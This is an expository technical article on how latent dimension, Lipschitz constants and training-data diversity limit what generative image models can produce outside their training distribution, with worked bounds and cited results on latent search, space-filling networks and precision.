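# Out-of-distribution generation: how training-data diversity and latent dimension affect what a generative model can produce

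## What it means for a generator to leave its training distribution

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sounds or texts resembling the examples in its training data. Out-of-distribution generation occurs when such a model produces something that has negligible probability under the distribution those examples came from. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019), Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi took a publicly available model trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and found an input that makes it output a handwritten digit, although the training set contained none.

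The researchers chose the digit as a target and ran an optimiser until they found an input that produced it. Random inputs to the same model produce faces.

### The parts of a generator

After training, the generator is a fixed function G that turns a list of k numbers, the latent vector z, into a list of n numbers, the output G(z). For a picture, the output numbers are the brightness values of each pixel in each colour channel. Latent space is the space of possible inputs, and k is the latent dimension. In normal use, z is a random sample from a simple distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

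The range of G is the set of all outputs it can produce from permitted inputs, so it depends on which inputs are permitted. A standard Gaussian in k dimensions excludes no vector, but the length of a draw is nearly always close to √k, or about 10 when k is 100. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) permit only vectors up to a fixed length r and point out that this discards an exponentially unlikely fraction of the outputs. Someone looking for a strange output may not care how unlikely it is, and may want a larger r.

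How far the range can spread also depends on the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which G can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖

If L is 5, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most five units. Standard network layers all have a finite L, though Bora and colleagues' general bound on L for a whole network grows exponentially with the number of layers. Theory is needed to determine what L and k together imply about the range of outputs a small latent space can produce.

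### Four families of model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train at the same time, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a latent vector, a short list of commonly 100 to 512 numbers, into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this judgement more accurate and the generator to make it less accurate.

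A variational autoencoder, or VAE, pairs an encoder, which maps an image to a narrow distribution over latent vectors, with a decoder, which maps a latent vector back to an image. The loss penalises poor reconstructions and encoder distributions that differ from the prior. Here too, the latent space usually has far fewer dimensions than the data. As Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, the decoder strictly gives a probability distribution centred on an image, and with the usual Gaussian choice that distribution has positive density everywhere, so a VAE can technically produce any image. For questions about range, it is sensible to treat the centre as G(z) and ignore the added pixel noise.

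A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so each image has one latent vector that produces it, and that vector has as many numbers as the image. Invertibility also makes the probability density of any image computable, and training maximises that density on the training data.

Diffusion models also start from an input the size of the data. Training adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise to real examples and fits a network to remove it. Generation starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Some samplers add fresh noise during these steps, so the starting noise alone does not determine the output. With a deterministic sampler, the output is again a function of a single latent vector, the starting noise. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains a network to predict the direction in which to move a sample from noise toward data. Diffusion models have overtaken GANs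 on many benchmarks, especially in how much of the data's variety they cover, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

Large image models typically run diffusion in an autoencoder's compressed space, not on pixels. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (Radovanovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the compression ratio as 48 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and 12 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. A few designs compress far less. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026), for example, reports its best results at ratios of 1.5 to 3.

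| Model | Numbers in the latent vector | Numbers in the image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE for handwritten digits (Bora and colleagues) | 20 | 784 | 39 |
| GAN for 64×64 faces (Bora and colleagues) | 100 | 12,288 | 123 |
| SDXL, 1024×1024 | 65,536 | 3,145,728 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, 1024×1024 | 262,144 | 3,145,728 | 12 |
| Sphere encoder, 256×256 | 65,536 | 196,608 | 3 |
| Normalizing flow, 32×32 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 1 |

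Latent dimension can range from 20 to a quarter of a million, and in a flow the image size fixes it. When a diffusion model works in a compressed space, its decoder still maps each latent to an image with more dimensions. The model therefore cannot produce an image outside the decoder's range, whatever latents the diffusion stage can generate.

### Four different claims

The sentence "this model can generate out-of-distribution images" has at least four readings, and the literature often runs them together.

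The weakest sense is reachability, which means that some permitted input reproduces the target closely, even if that input would rarely be drawn. The digit from the face generator is reachable in this sense. For some architectures, nearly every output is. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that diffusion models with deterministic samplers can almost always produce any given output from some noise input, though the proof does not guarantee that finding that input is computationally feasible.

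A stronger claim is that the input looks like an ordinary draw from the prior. This matters to anyone who runs a public service and screens inputs before running the model. A vector of length 40 in a 100-dimensional latent space would be easy to spot. Pasquini and colleagues constrained their search so that the inputs it found would pass standard statistical tests for a genuine draw, and nearly all of them did. An input can look ordinary and still be extremely improbable. A particular sequence of 100 coin tosses with 50 heads looks unremarkable, but its chance of coming up is about one in 10³⁰. Similarly, the region of latent space that yields a digit can sit among typical draws and still be so small that no draw ever lands in it.

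Most users would care about the frequency claim, which is that such outputs occur at a noticeable rate when the inputs are random. Testing it requires counting these outputs over many samples. An output that turns up often must be reachable from ordinary inputs, but an output can be reachable without turning up often.

The remaining claim is that a generator can combine familiar features in new ways. Suppose every training picture shows a red cube or a blue ball, and the model produces a blue cube. The picture may be close to the training data in pixels, but the combination is new. Shuffling the pixels of a face, by contrast, produces an image far from the training data without combining any features in a new way. Distance in pixels is therefore a poor guide to this kind of novelty. A search towards a chosen target cannot demonstrate it either, because the person running the search supplied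 the content.

A normalizing flow can be able to produce a picture yet almost never produce it when sampled at random. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. They then gave it pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Because the network is invertible, every house-number picture has a latent vector that produces it, and that vector can be computed without any search. The prior gives these vectors only slightly less density than it gives the vectors of CIFAR-10 pictures.

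In pixel space, the model even assigns the house numbers a higher density than the pictures it trained on. Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, where lower means denser, and the house numbers scored 2.389 against 3.464 for held-out CIFAR-10 pictures. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density at a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times greater. Yet random samples from this model never look like house numbers, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) stress in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*.

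Their explanation is that density is probability per unit of volume, so a very dense region can be too small to hold much probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but almost all its draws lie about √3072, or 55, away from it. They offered this account of Glow as a conjecture, and another group had already considered it and judged that it was not the crucial factor. The separation between density and sampling does not depend on which group is right. "Never" means never among the samples people looked at, which limits how high the rate could be but does not show that it is exactly zero.

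### Latent search and its errors

If a generator G is not invertible, testing whether it can produce a given image requires searching its latent space. This latent search, which many papers call inversion, keeps the trained generator's weights fixed. It starts with a vector z drawn from the prior, computes G(z) and measures its distance from the target image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then gives the direction in which to shift each coordinate of z to reduce that distance. The search takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

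Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, described this procedure for GANs and tested it on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on 30 of the alphabets. The search then reproduced characters from the other 20, mostly with sharp detail, though one attempt failed badly. They also tested how keeping z consistent with the prior affects reconstruction. With a Gaussian prior, a penalty on the mean and spread of the coordinates left the average absolute pixel error at 0.020. With a uniform prior, clipping each coordinate to the allowed interval raised the error from 0.023 to 0.045. Creswell and Bharath suggested that the method might help with one-shot learning, in which a model learns a new character from a single example. It might, but the experiment shows only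 that the generator can produce such characters when the search is given them as targets.

A successful search settles that a target is reachable. A failed one is harder to read. The nearest point in the generator's range may really be far away, and the distance to it is the representation error:

min over permitted z of ‖G(z) − x‖

The optimiser may instead have stopped in a poor local minimum and missed a better input. The error remaining after a search is therefore an upper bound on the representation error. To address this, Bora and colleagues ran the search several times and kept the best result (ten starts of 1,000 steps each for digits, two of 500 for faces). They also tested the search on the generator's own outputs, for which the representation error is zero by construction, and it recovered them almost perfectly. They then assumed that the search works as well on real images. That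 seems reasonable for held-out faces, but it is a bigger assumption for targets far outside the generator's range, which the check did not cover.

*Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes invertible networks as having zero representation error by design, whereas a GAN may be unable to represent a particular image because of its architecture, its training data, or a failure to cover all of that data.

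Most experiments report the error as mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference between target and output averaged over all n values, or as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the same quantity in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

so an MSE of 0.01 is 20 dB, and here higher is better. Cutting the MSE tenfold adds 10 dB, and halving it adds about 3. An MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per value, a tenth of the full brightness range, which is visible but usually leaves the subject recognisable.

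If a target's pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blank mid-grey rectangle would score an MSE of 0.083, or 10.8 dB, so a search that ends near there has recovered almost nothing of the target. Bora and colleagues measured 0.005, or 23 dB, for held-out digits from the same dataset the VAE had trained on, so even familiar material is not reconstructed perfectly from 20 numbers. Their figure for faces is 0.020, but those pixels run from −1 to 1. Rescaling them to the interval from 0 to 1 divides the squared error by four and gives 0.005 again. Both measures compare images pixel by pixel and ignore content, so a crisp digit shifted two pixels to the left can score worse than a blur in the right place.

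### Why "data diversity" has no single measure

Unlike error, the variety of a training set has no unit, because a collection can vary in one respect and stay uniform in another. For example, Pasquini and colleagues made one of their training sets by giving handwritten digits random background colours. This greatly increased the number of colours, but there were still only ten digits.

Some experiments measure variety as pixel entropy, roughly how unpredictable the pixel values are across a sample of images. Others count the classes in the training set, such as kinds of animal or object, or the distinct combinations of attributes, such as which shapes appear in which colours. These three measures can rank two datasets differently. For example, adding a class of white objects on white backgrounds raises the class count but may well lower the pixel entropy.

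Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent factors needed to describe a point in the data, is another candidate measure of diversity. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that estimates for common image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. Intrinsic dimension bears on how large a latent space a model needs, but it counts the directions in which the data vary and doesn't measure how far they extend in each direction. Pixel entropy can also be misleading, since a folder of television static scores close to the maximum even though all the pictures look the same.

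## What theory says about latent dimension and reach

A linear generator multiplies the latent vector by a fixed matrix, so each of the k latent coordinates sets how much of one fixed pattern goes into the image. Its range, the set of images it can produce, is a k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of images. The output closest to any target is the target's perpendicular projection onto that subspace, which can be computed from a formula rather than by a search that might fail.

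### A linear generator on small colour images

A 32×32 colour image has n = 3,072 numbers. Measure each of them from mid-grey, and call the sum of their squares the image's energy. Let the target be a random vector and the subspace a random k-dimensional one. Rotating the axes until the first k of them span the subspace changes no lengths. The target's n squared coordinates add up to its energy and, by symmetry, have equal expectations, so the first k hold k/n of the energy on average. The generator misses an expected share of

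1 − k/n

which is 0.967 at k = 100, 0.833 at k = 512 and zero at k = n.

This looks even worse in decibels. The best output of the 100-dimensional generator scores 10.9 dB against static whose values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, hardly better than the 10.8 dB of a blank grey rectangle. A 512-dimensional generator scores 11.6 dB, and reaching 20 dB takes about 2,700 dimensions. Choosing better patterns doesn't help, because static has the same expected energy in every direction.

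Natural images are much easier to reproduce than static, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A generator with 768 patterns, each a 2×2 block in one colour channel, captures a quarter of the energy of static, as the formula predicts. But if any two values in the same block have a correlation of 0.9 (an illustrative figure), it captures (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4 of the energy, or 92.5%, and loses only fine detail. Fitting the patterns to photographs does better still, because least squares finds the k directions that hold the most energy in the training images. Most photographs are smooth in this way, so patterns fitted to faces should also give a recognisable blur of a car.

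A nonlinear generator can produce outputs that span a large space from only a few latent dimensions. For example, images with 3,072 values, all zero except one, lie along 3,072 perpendicular axes, so a linear generator needs 3,072 latent dimensions to produce them all. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (Kamath, Karmalkar and Price, 2019) describes a nonlinear network that needs only two. The direction of its two-number latent vector selects which value is non-zero, and the vector's length sets the size of that value. Adding the outputs of k such networks gives a generator with 2k latent dimensions that can produce every vector with k non-zero entries.

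This map has to be steep, because each of the 3,072 values needs two slivers of the circle, one for positive and one for negative, and the output has to rise from zero and fall back within each sliver. On a circle of radius 1, with outputs of size 1, that requires a Lipschitz constant of about 2,000.

### Extra dimensions are idle without varied data

The latent dimension k limits how many patterns a linear generator can use, and a small training set can limit it further. N distinct training images span at most N directions. Any part of an output perpendicular to all of them can only add error, so the best-fitting generator has no such part, and its range has at most about min(k, N) dimensions. With 50 training images and k = 512, about 460 latent dimensions are unused. The generator then fails to reproduce 0.984 of the energy of static, compared with 0.833 if it used all 512 patterns.

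The images also have to lie along different directions. Ten thousand exposures of one scene that differ only in an overall scale factor all lie along a single direction. Data diversity in this setting means the number of independent directions in the training set or, more realistically, the number that carry noticeable energy. Television static is also close to the maximum by this measure, and a linear generator with k = n, fitted to enough of it, can produce every possible image.

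How much the spare dimensions can affect the output depends on the training method. VAE and GAN training feeds random values into all k coordinates, so the loss penalises any stray patterns those values produce. A plain autoencoder has no prior, so during training its decoder receives only the latent vectors of encoded training images. If those vectors leave some latent directions unused, the weights acting on these directions can keep their random starting values. A latent search with no limits on its inputs could then exploit those weights.

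### Counting what a deep generator can reach

A deep generator's range is curved, so the projection formula no longer applies. A counting argument can replace it, and the only property of the network it requires is the Lipschitz constant L, which is finite for all standard networks.

Let the permitted inputs fill a ball of radius r in k dimensions. Every point in a ball of radius R in n-dimensional image space must lie within distance d of some output.

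Suppose we place marker inputs in the latent ball, each more than d/L from all the others, until no more fit. Every input in the ball is then within d/L of a marker. The balls of radius d/(2L) around the markers do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius r + d/(2L). Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2Lr/d)^k markers.

Inputs that are d/L apart have outputs at most d apart. Every output therefore lies within d of some marker's output, and every target lies within 2d of one. So balls of radius 2d around the markers' outputs cover the whole target ball. Volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius, so covering it takes at least (R/2d)^n balls. Hence

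(1 + 2Lr/d)^k ≥ (R/2d)^n

and, taking logarithms,

k ≥ n log(R/2d) / log(1 + 2Lr/d)

With R = 1, d = 0.05 and Lr = 10, the bound is k ≥ 0.38n, or about 1,180 dimensions for a 32×32 colour image. The product Lr limits how far the outputs can spread, since no two of them can be more than 2Lr apart. Because Lr appears inside a logarithm, the bound falls slowly as the generator gets steeper:

| Lr (with R = 1, d = 0.05, n = 3,072) | Smallest k, approximately |
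|---|---|
| 10 | 1,180 |
| 1,000 | 670 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 |
| 3,072⁵, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 160 |

The last row is a rough worst case for a five-layer network, based on the general bound on L from Bora and colleagues. Solving for Lr instead gives the stretching required for a given latent dimension. A generator with 512 latent dimensions needs an Lr of at least 25,000, and one with 100 needs about 10²⁹.

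Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2021), in *Lipschitz widths*, prove this second form of the bound, a minimum on the Lipschitz constant, with slightly different constants. Their version holds for any compact set of targets, with (R/2d)^n replaced by the number of balls needed to cover the set.

A distance of 0.05 is a strict standard, equivalent to about 37 dB for static. At 20 dB and the same ratio of Lr to R, the formula gives only about 280 dimensions, though spacing the markers more closely in the proof raises that to about 475.

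For natural images the bound is very loose, because it requires the generator to reach every point in the ball, and nearly all of those points are static. If the targets of interest fill only a 50-dimensional ball inside image space, 50 replaces 3,072 in the argument and the minimum latent dimension drops from 1,180 to about 20. Estimates of intrinsic dimension for image datasets are low, so the bound does not rule out a generator with 100 latent dimensions that covers all the photographs of interest.

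The bound also does not rule out any single target. With k = 100 and Lr = 10, the points within 0.05 of the range make up at most about 10⁻²⁸¹² of the unit ball's volume, but the bound does not determine which images those are. A face generator can therefore reach a handwritten digit without violating the bound.

### Networks that fill space from a few inputs

If L can be arbitrarily large, the counting argument does not rule out reaching everything from a single latent number. In *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, Bailey and Telgarsky (2018) build ReLU networks that do this to any desired accuracy. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

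Their building block is the tent map, a zigzag between 0 and 1. Call the version with m straight pieces t_m. As x runs from 0 to 1, the point (x, t_m(x)) sweeps up and down the unit square m times and passes within 1/m of everything in it. For more outputs, the network computes

(x, t_m(x), t_m²(x), t_m³(x), …)

where the number of pieces goes up by a factor of m at each step. With m = 10 this works much like reading off decimal digits. The first digit of x fixes the first output to within a tenth, the second digit fixes the second output, and so on, except that some digits count backwards. Feeding one tent map into another multiplies their numbers of pieces, so a modest stack of layers produces an enormous number of teeth.

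Bailey and Telgarsky measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The target is the uniform distribution on the n-dimensional unit cube. For a network with k uniform inputs, D layers and an average of w units per layer, the error is at most

√n · ⌊(w − n)/k⌋^(−⌊D / ⌈(n − k)/k⌉⌋)

where the half-brackets round down or up to a whole number. With k and n fixed, it shrinks exponentially in depth but only polynomially in width.

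Bailey and Telgarsky also prove a nearly matching lower bound. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, at most (e·w/k + e)^(kD) of them, where e is 2.718. Each piece of the range has at most k dimensions, so it can pass close to only a small part of an n-dimensional cube. It follows that no ReLU network of this size gets the error below a constant times

(e·w/k + e)^(−kD/(n − k))

where the constant depends on k and n.

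For 32×32 colour images, these formulas show that with 100 latent dimensions, a network of about 30 layers with 4,072 units each is enough to come within 0.1 of every value of every possible image, which is 20 dB or better. Many networks in use are larger. However, the function this network computes is extremely steep. Its fastest zigzags have 10³⁰ pieces, which is roughly the stretching that the covering bound requires. Each latent coordinate also needs about 31 decimal digits, while an ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven. With a single latent dimension, the same construction needs about 3,070 layers.

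A low latent dimension therefore limits reach only when the network's size or its stretching is also limited. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) illustrates the limit on stretching with a set of points on infinitely many perpendicular axes, at distances from the origin that shrink slowly to zero. Covering this set takes very many balls. Continuous maps can still describe it with few parameters, but the maps from the parameters back to the points need Lipschitz constants that grow without limit.

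Later work extends the construction beyond the uniform cube. *Constructive Universal High-Dimensional Distribution Generation through Deep ReLU Networks* (Perekrestenko, Müller and Bölcskei, 2020) uses one uniform input to approximate any two-dimensional distribution with a Lipschitz density. The paper compares the process to a brush moving along a zigzag, which deposits more probability in a region the longer it stays there. *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks* (Perekrestenko, Eberhard and Bölcskei, 2021) generalizes this to every distribution with bounded support in any number of dimensions. Using one input instead of n independent inputs loses no accuracy, provided that the depth can grow without limit.

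Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models*, treat data on a curved surface whose intrinsic dimension is below the number of pixels. Earlier theory had used one more latent input than the surface has dimensions. They prove that any number of inputs is enough, even one. When there are more inputs than surface dimensions, the network width in their theorem grows as a power of 1/error. Otherwise, including when the two numbers are equal, it grows faster than any power. This width is an upper bound, so the theorem does not show that networks must be this wide. The bound is also loose when the two numbers are equal, as in one of their simulations, where a network with two hidden layers of ten units successfully mapped a square onto a square.

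A model whose latent dimension k equals its output dimension n needs no folding, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a common type of block with equal input and output dimensions can produce every output.

### Possible networks and trained networks

The space-filling theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Perekrestenko and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that they do not address learning. Bailey and Telgarsky ran small experiments with GANs on handwritten digits, varying the architecture and the noise distribution, and found the results inconclusive. They could not separate what the networks could represent from the effects of training.

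Wang and colleagues got ordinary ReLU networks to fill space in two and three dimensions by training them to minimise the Wasserstein distance between their outputs and points spread evenly over a square, a cylinder or a cube. With a one-dimensional input, the output was a curve that folded more tightly as training went on.

| Target | Inputs | Hidden layers × units |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2 × 10 |
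| Square | 1 | 5 × 200 |
| Cylinder | 2 | 3 × 25 |
| Cylinder | 1 | 7 × 250 |
| Cube | 3 | 3 × 128 |
| Cube | 2 | 4 × 256 |
| Cube | 1 | 5 × 256 |

For each target, the networks reached similar accuracy. For the square, dropping one input raised the number of weights from about 160 to about 160,000. The increase was much smaller for the cube, so the table doesn't reliably show how many more weights a network needs when it has one fewer input.

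In all of these runs, the training points already filled the target, and the curve folded because any gap in its coverage raised the loss. When a generator trains on faces, failing to pass near a handwritten digit does not raise the loss, so training does not push the generator to fill the rest of image space. It may pass near a digit anyway, since a continuous generator has to cross the space between its clusters of training data, but the space-filling theorems are no reason to expect it.

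### The recovery theorem and its representation error

The best-known theorem about searching a generator's latent space comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. Each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixel values, plus noise. Bora and colleagues search for a latent vector whose output would give nearly the same measurements.

Let x be the true image, A the matrix of random Gaussian weights, and y = Ax + η the measurements, where η is the noise. The search returns an input ẑ of length at most r for which ‖y − AG(ẑ)‖ is within ε of the smallest possible value. If the number of measurements is at least a constant times k log(Lr/δ), then with probability exponentially close to 1

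‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6 · min over ‖z‖ ≤ r of ‖G(z) − x‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε + 2δ

The last three terms are the noise, the optimiser's shortfall, and a slack δ that shrinks quickly as measurements are added. The minimum is the representation error, which the theorem does not limit. The guarantee is strong when the image is close to the range. When the image is far away, the bound allows an error up to six times that of the best available output, plus the other terms, and a result that far off may be useless.

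The experiments show the same floor on error. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, the VAE with 20 latent dimensions did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso did with 400. Lasso is a standard method that assumes most pixels are zero. The VAE's results stopped improving after about 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it at some point above 500. For faces, Lasso overtook the generative model after more than 5,000 measurements out of 12,288. Further measurements give more information about the image, but the reconstruction still has to lie in the model's range. Bora and colleagues expected a stronger model with a larger latent dimension to make better use of the extra measurements.

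The number of measurements has the same form as the logarithm of the number of markers in the covering argument, because the proof uses the same kind of markers. In general, no method can work with substantially fewer measurements. Two groups proved this independently in 2019 by constructing Lipschitz generators that need that many. Liu and Scarlett (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models*, used a generator that outputs sparse vectors. Kamath and colleagues built one with a huge number of outputs that are all far apart, so recovering an output amounts to decoding a long message.

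### How much information the input has to carry

At a resolution of d, a generator has roughly (Lr/d)^k distinguishable outputs, so picking one of them takes about

k log₂(Lr/d)

bits. With k = 100, Lr = 10 and d = 0.05, that is about 760 bits. Specifying an arbitrary point of the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions takes at least n log₂(R/2d) bits at the accuracy of the covering argument, or about 10,200. A generator that matches arbitrary targets closely must therefore accept at least that much information through its input. Raising k supplies it in proportion, while extra stretching supplies it only logarithmically.

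A generator can come close to using this whole capacity. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk construct one by dividing the latent cube into small cells, assigning a chosen target to the centre of each, and letting the output fade to zero at the cell's edges. If the Lipschitz constant is 2^b times the radius of the target set, each latent coordinate in this construction carries b bits.

Computer arithmetic also limits how many different images a generator can produce. A hundred 32-bit inputs hold 3,200 bits, about one for each colour value in a 32×32 image, and a steeper network does not add any. The space-filling generator with 100 inputs exists as a mathematical function, but 32-bit inputs cannot select every image in its range.

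In ordinary sampling, the bits come from a random number generator. If the roughly 2⁷⁶⁰ distinguishable outputs were equally likely, the probability of drawing a particular one would be about 10⁻²³⁰. The probability of drawing something from a category such as "handwritten digits" can be far higher, because the category may include many of these outputs. In a latent search, the bits come from the target, which guides every step.

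The weights hold information too. Perekrestenko and colleagues count the bits needed to write down their 2021 network and find that, for histogram distributions, the number matches the theoretical minimum needed to describe the distribution. If a network has memorised its training images, the input only has to identify which one to produce, and 16 bits are enough to choose among 60,000. For a target unlike any training image, the weights can contribute general patterns such as edges and smooth shading, and the input has to supply the rest.

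## Why varied data makes some stray samples unavoidable

A generator can produce images unlike its training data even when nobody searches for them. Suppose the data fall into separate clusters, such as pictures of horses and pictures of cars, with nothing in between. Any continuous generator that covers both clusters from a single Gaussian prior will put some random samples in the gap. The number of clusters is another measure of data diversity, and the share of stray samples rises with it.

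### Two clusters on a line

Suppose the data consist of two numbers a distance D apart, each making up half the dataset, and the generator has one latent coordinate and Lipschitz constant L. Some inputs produce the left number and some the right, so a continuous generator must also produce every value in between. Since its output changes by at most L per unit of input, crossing from one number to the other takes up an interval of the latent line at least D/L long, and every draw from that interval produces a stray sample.

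If both numbers are to come up equally often, the crossing has to sit in the middle, where the Gaussian is densest. The share of strays is then at least

2Φ(D/2L) − 1 ≈ 0.4 D/L

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. With D/L = 0.1 this is 4%. A steeper generator lowers the share, but no finite L brings it to zero. Moving the crossing out to z = 2 also helps, cutting the strays to 0.5%, but the right-hand number then makes up only 2% of the output.

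Extra latent dimensions don't reduce the share of stray samples when there are two clusters. A path of permitted inputs joins any two latent vectors, whatever k is, so the generator's output still has to cross the gap. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when its boundary moves outward by a fixed distance. A flat cut through the middle is therefore the best way to divide the latent space in two, and it still produces the same 4% of stray samples.

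Leaving the gap as empty as it is in the data can require an enormous L. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, consider an even mixture of two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres D apart. They prove that a generator matching it exactly needs

L ≥ σ exp(D²/8σ²)

which is 90σ when D = 6σ and about 270,000σ when D = 10σ. Tolerating a few per cent of strays is much cheaper, since L = 100σ already gives D/L = 0.1 in the second case. When they trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 numbers from such mixtures, both networks put about as little probability between the clusters as their measured Lipschitz constants allowed.

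### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a generator's samples match the data. Precision is the probability that a random sample lies inside the support of the data distribution, the region where real examples can occur. Recall is the share of the data distribution that lies within the generator's range. A generator that always outputs the same perfect image of a horse has a precision of 1 and a recall near 0.

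Nobody knows the exact support of a distribution of photographs, so researchers estimate it from neighbours. A generated image counts as inside the support if it is closer to some real image than that real image is to, say, its fifth-nearest real neighbour. The distances are usually measured between classifier features rather than pixels. A blurred or malformed horse may fail this test just as a blend of horse and car does, so errors that have nothing to do with gaps also lower the measured precision.

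### Many clusters

Issenhuth, Mary and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal precision for GANs*, extend the argument to m clusters. They label each latent vector with the cluster nearest to its output, which divides the latent space into m cells. They call a generator well-balanced if every cell has probability 1/m.

Let D now be the smallest distance between any two clusters. An input on the border between two cells has an output at least D/2 from both clusters, so the input must move D/(2L) before its output can reach either one. Every border therefore lies inside a layer, D/L thick, of inputs that produce stray samples, as on the line. Precision is highest when the cells are arranged so that these layers hold as little probability as possible.

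For a well-balanced generator with a recall of 1, m ≤ k + 1 and a large enough L, the 2023 version of the paper gives the bound

precision ≤ 1 − exp(−3/2) · (D/L) · √(log m)

With D/L = 0.1 that is about 0.966 for 10 clusters and 0.941 for 1,000.

The true limits are lower. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to each cell in turn and adding up the layers gives

precision ≤ m · (1 − Φ(t + D/2L))

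where t is the value that a standard Gaussian number exceeds with probability 1/m. This comes to 0.915 for 10 clusters and 0.844 for 1,000, and it holds for any latent dimension. The paper's lemma makes the layer twice as thick as its proof supports. The calculation here uses the thinner layer, so the published figures survive the correction.

An earlier paper had shown that precision falls towards zero as clusters multiply. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, hold the recall β fixed and find that for large m

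precision ≤ exp(−D²/8L²) · exp(−(D/2L) · √(2 log βm))

The limit falls extremely slowly as the number of clusters grows. At D/L = 0.1 and full recall, the formula gives 0.83 for a thousand clusters and 0.77 for a million, and the limit drops below one half only with more than 10⁴¹ clusters. The ratio D/L matters far more. With 1,000 clusters, raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers the isoperimetric limit from 0.84 to 0.17. Tanielian and colleagues varied both quantities in a two-dimensional toy dataset and found that precision came close to zero with 25 clusters spaced 27 units apart.

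### Where extra latent dimensions help

With more than two clusters, the latent dimension affects how well the cells can fit together. Take ten equally likely clusters, all the same distance apart, with D/L = 0.1 again. In one latent dimension, the cells must be intervals in a row, and 28% of all draws fall in the nine borders between them. In two dimensions, ten equal slices meeting at the centre reduce this to about 19%. In nine or more dimensions, the best arrangement lowers it to about 10%.

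That arrangement starts from m equidistant points in latent space and assigns each latent vector to the nearest point. The cells are cones that meet at the origin, and every cell borders every other. Three equidistant points form a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which needs three. In general, m points need m − 1 dimensions, which is why the condition is m ≤ k + 1. Issenhuth and colleagues call this division a simplicial cluster. They rely on a theorem that Milman and Neeman proved in 2022, which shows that it has the smallest border of any division into equal parts. For more than k + 1 clusters, the best division is not known.

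To show that a generator can get near this limit, Issenhuth and colleagues build one that sends the interior of each cell to the centre of its cluster and blends the centres in layers near the borders. To keep the blending within the Lipschitz constant, they widen these layers by a factor of √m, which makes the guarantee useless for large m. This factor comes from their way of blending, and Kirszbraun's theorem, a classical result on extending Lipschitz functions, shows that the layers can be filled in at their original thickness without exceeding the Lipschitz constant. A continuous function can therefore attain the shares of 28%, 19% and 10% if each cluster is a single point.

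### What happens in trained GANs

Issenhuth and colleagues trained GANs with latent dimensions from 2 to 128 or more. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-3, which contains only the horses, cars and boats from CIFAR-10. Measured precision, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.9 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
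| CIFAR-3 | 5.3 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Synthetic CIFAR-10 | 7.3 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

Precision climbs steeply and then levels off. Across the three CIFAR datasets, it levels off at a lower value when there are more classes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

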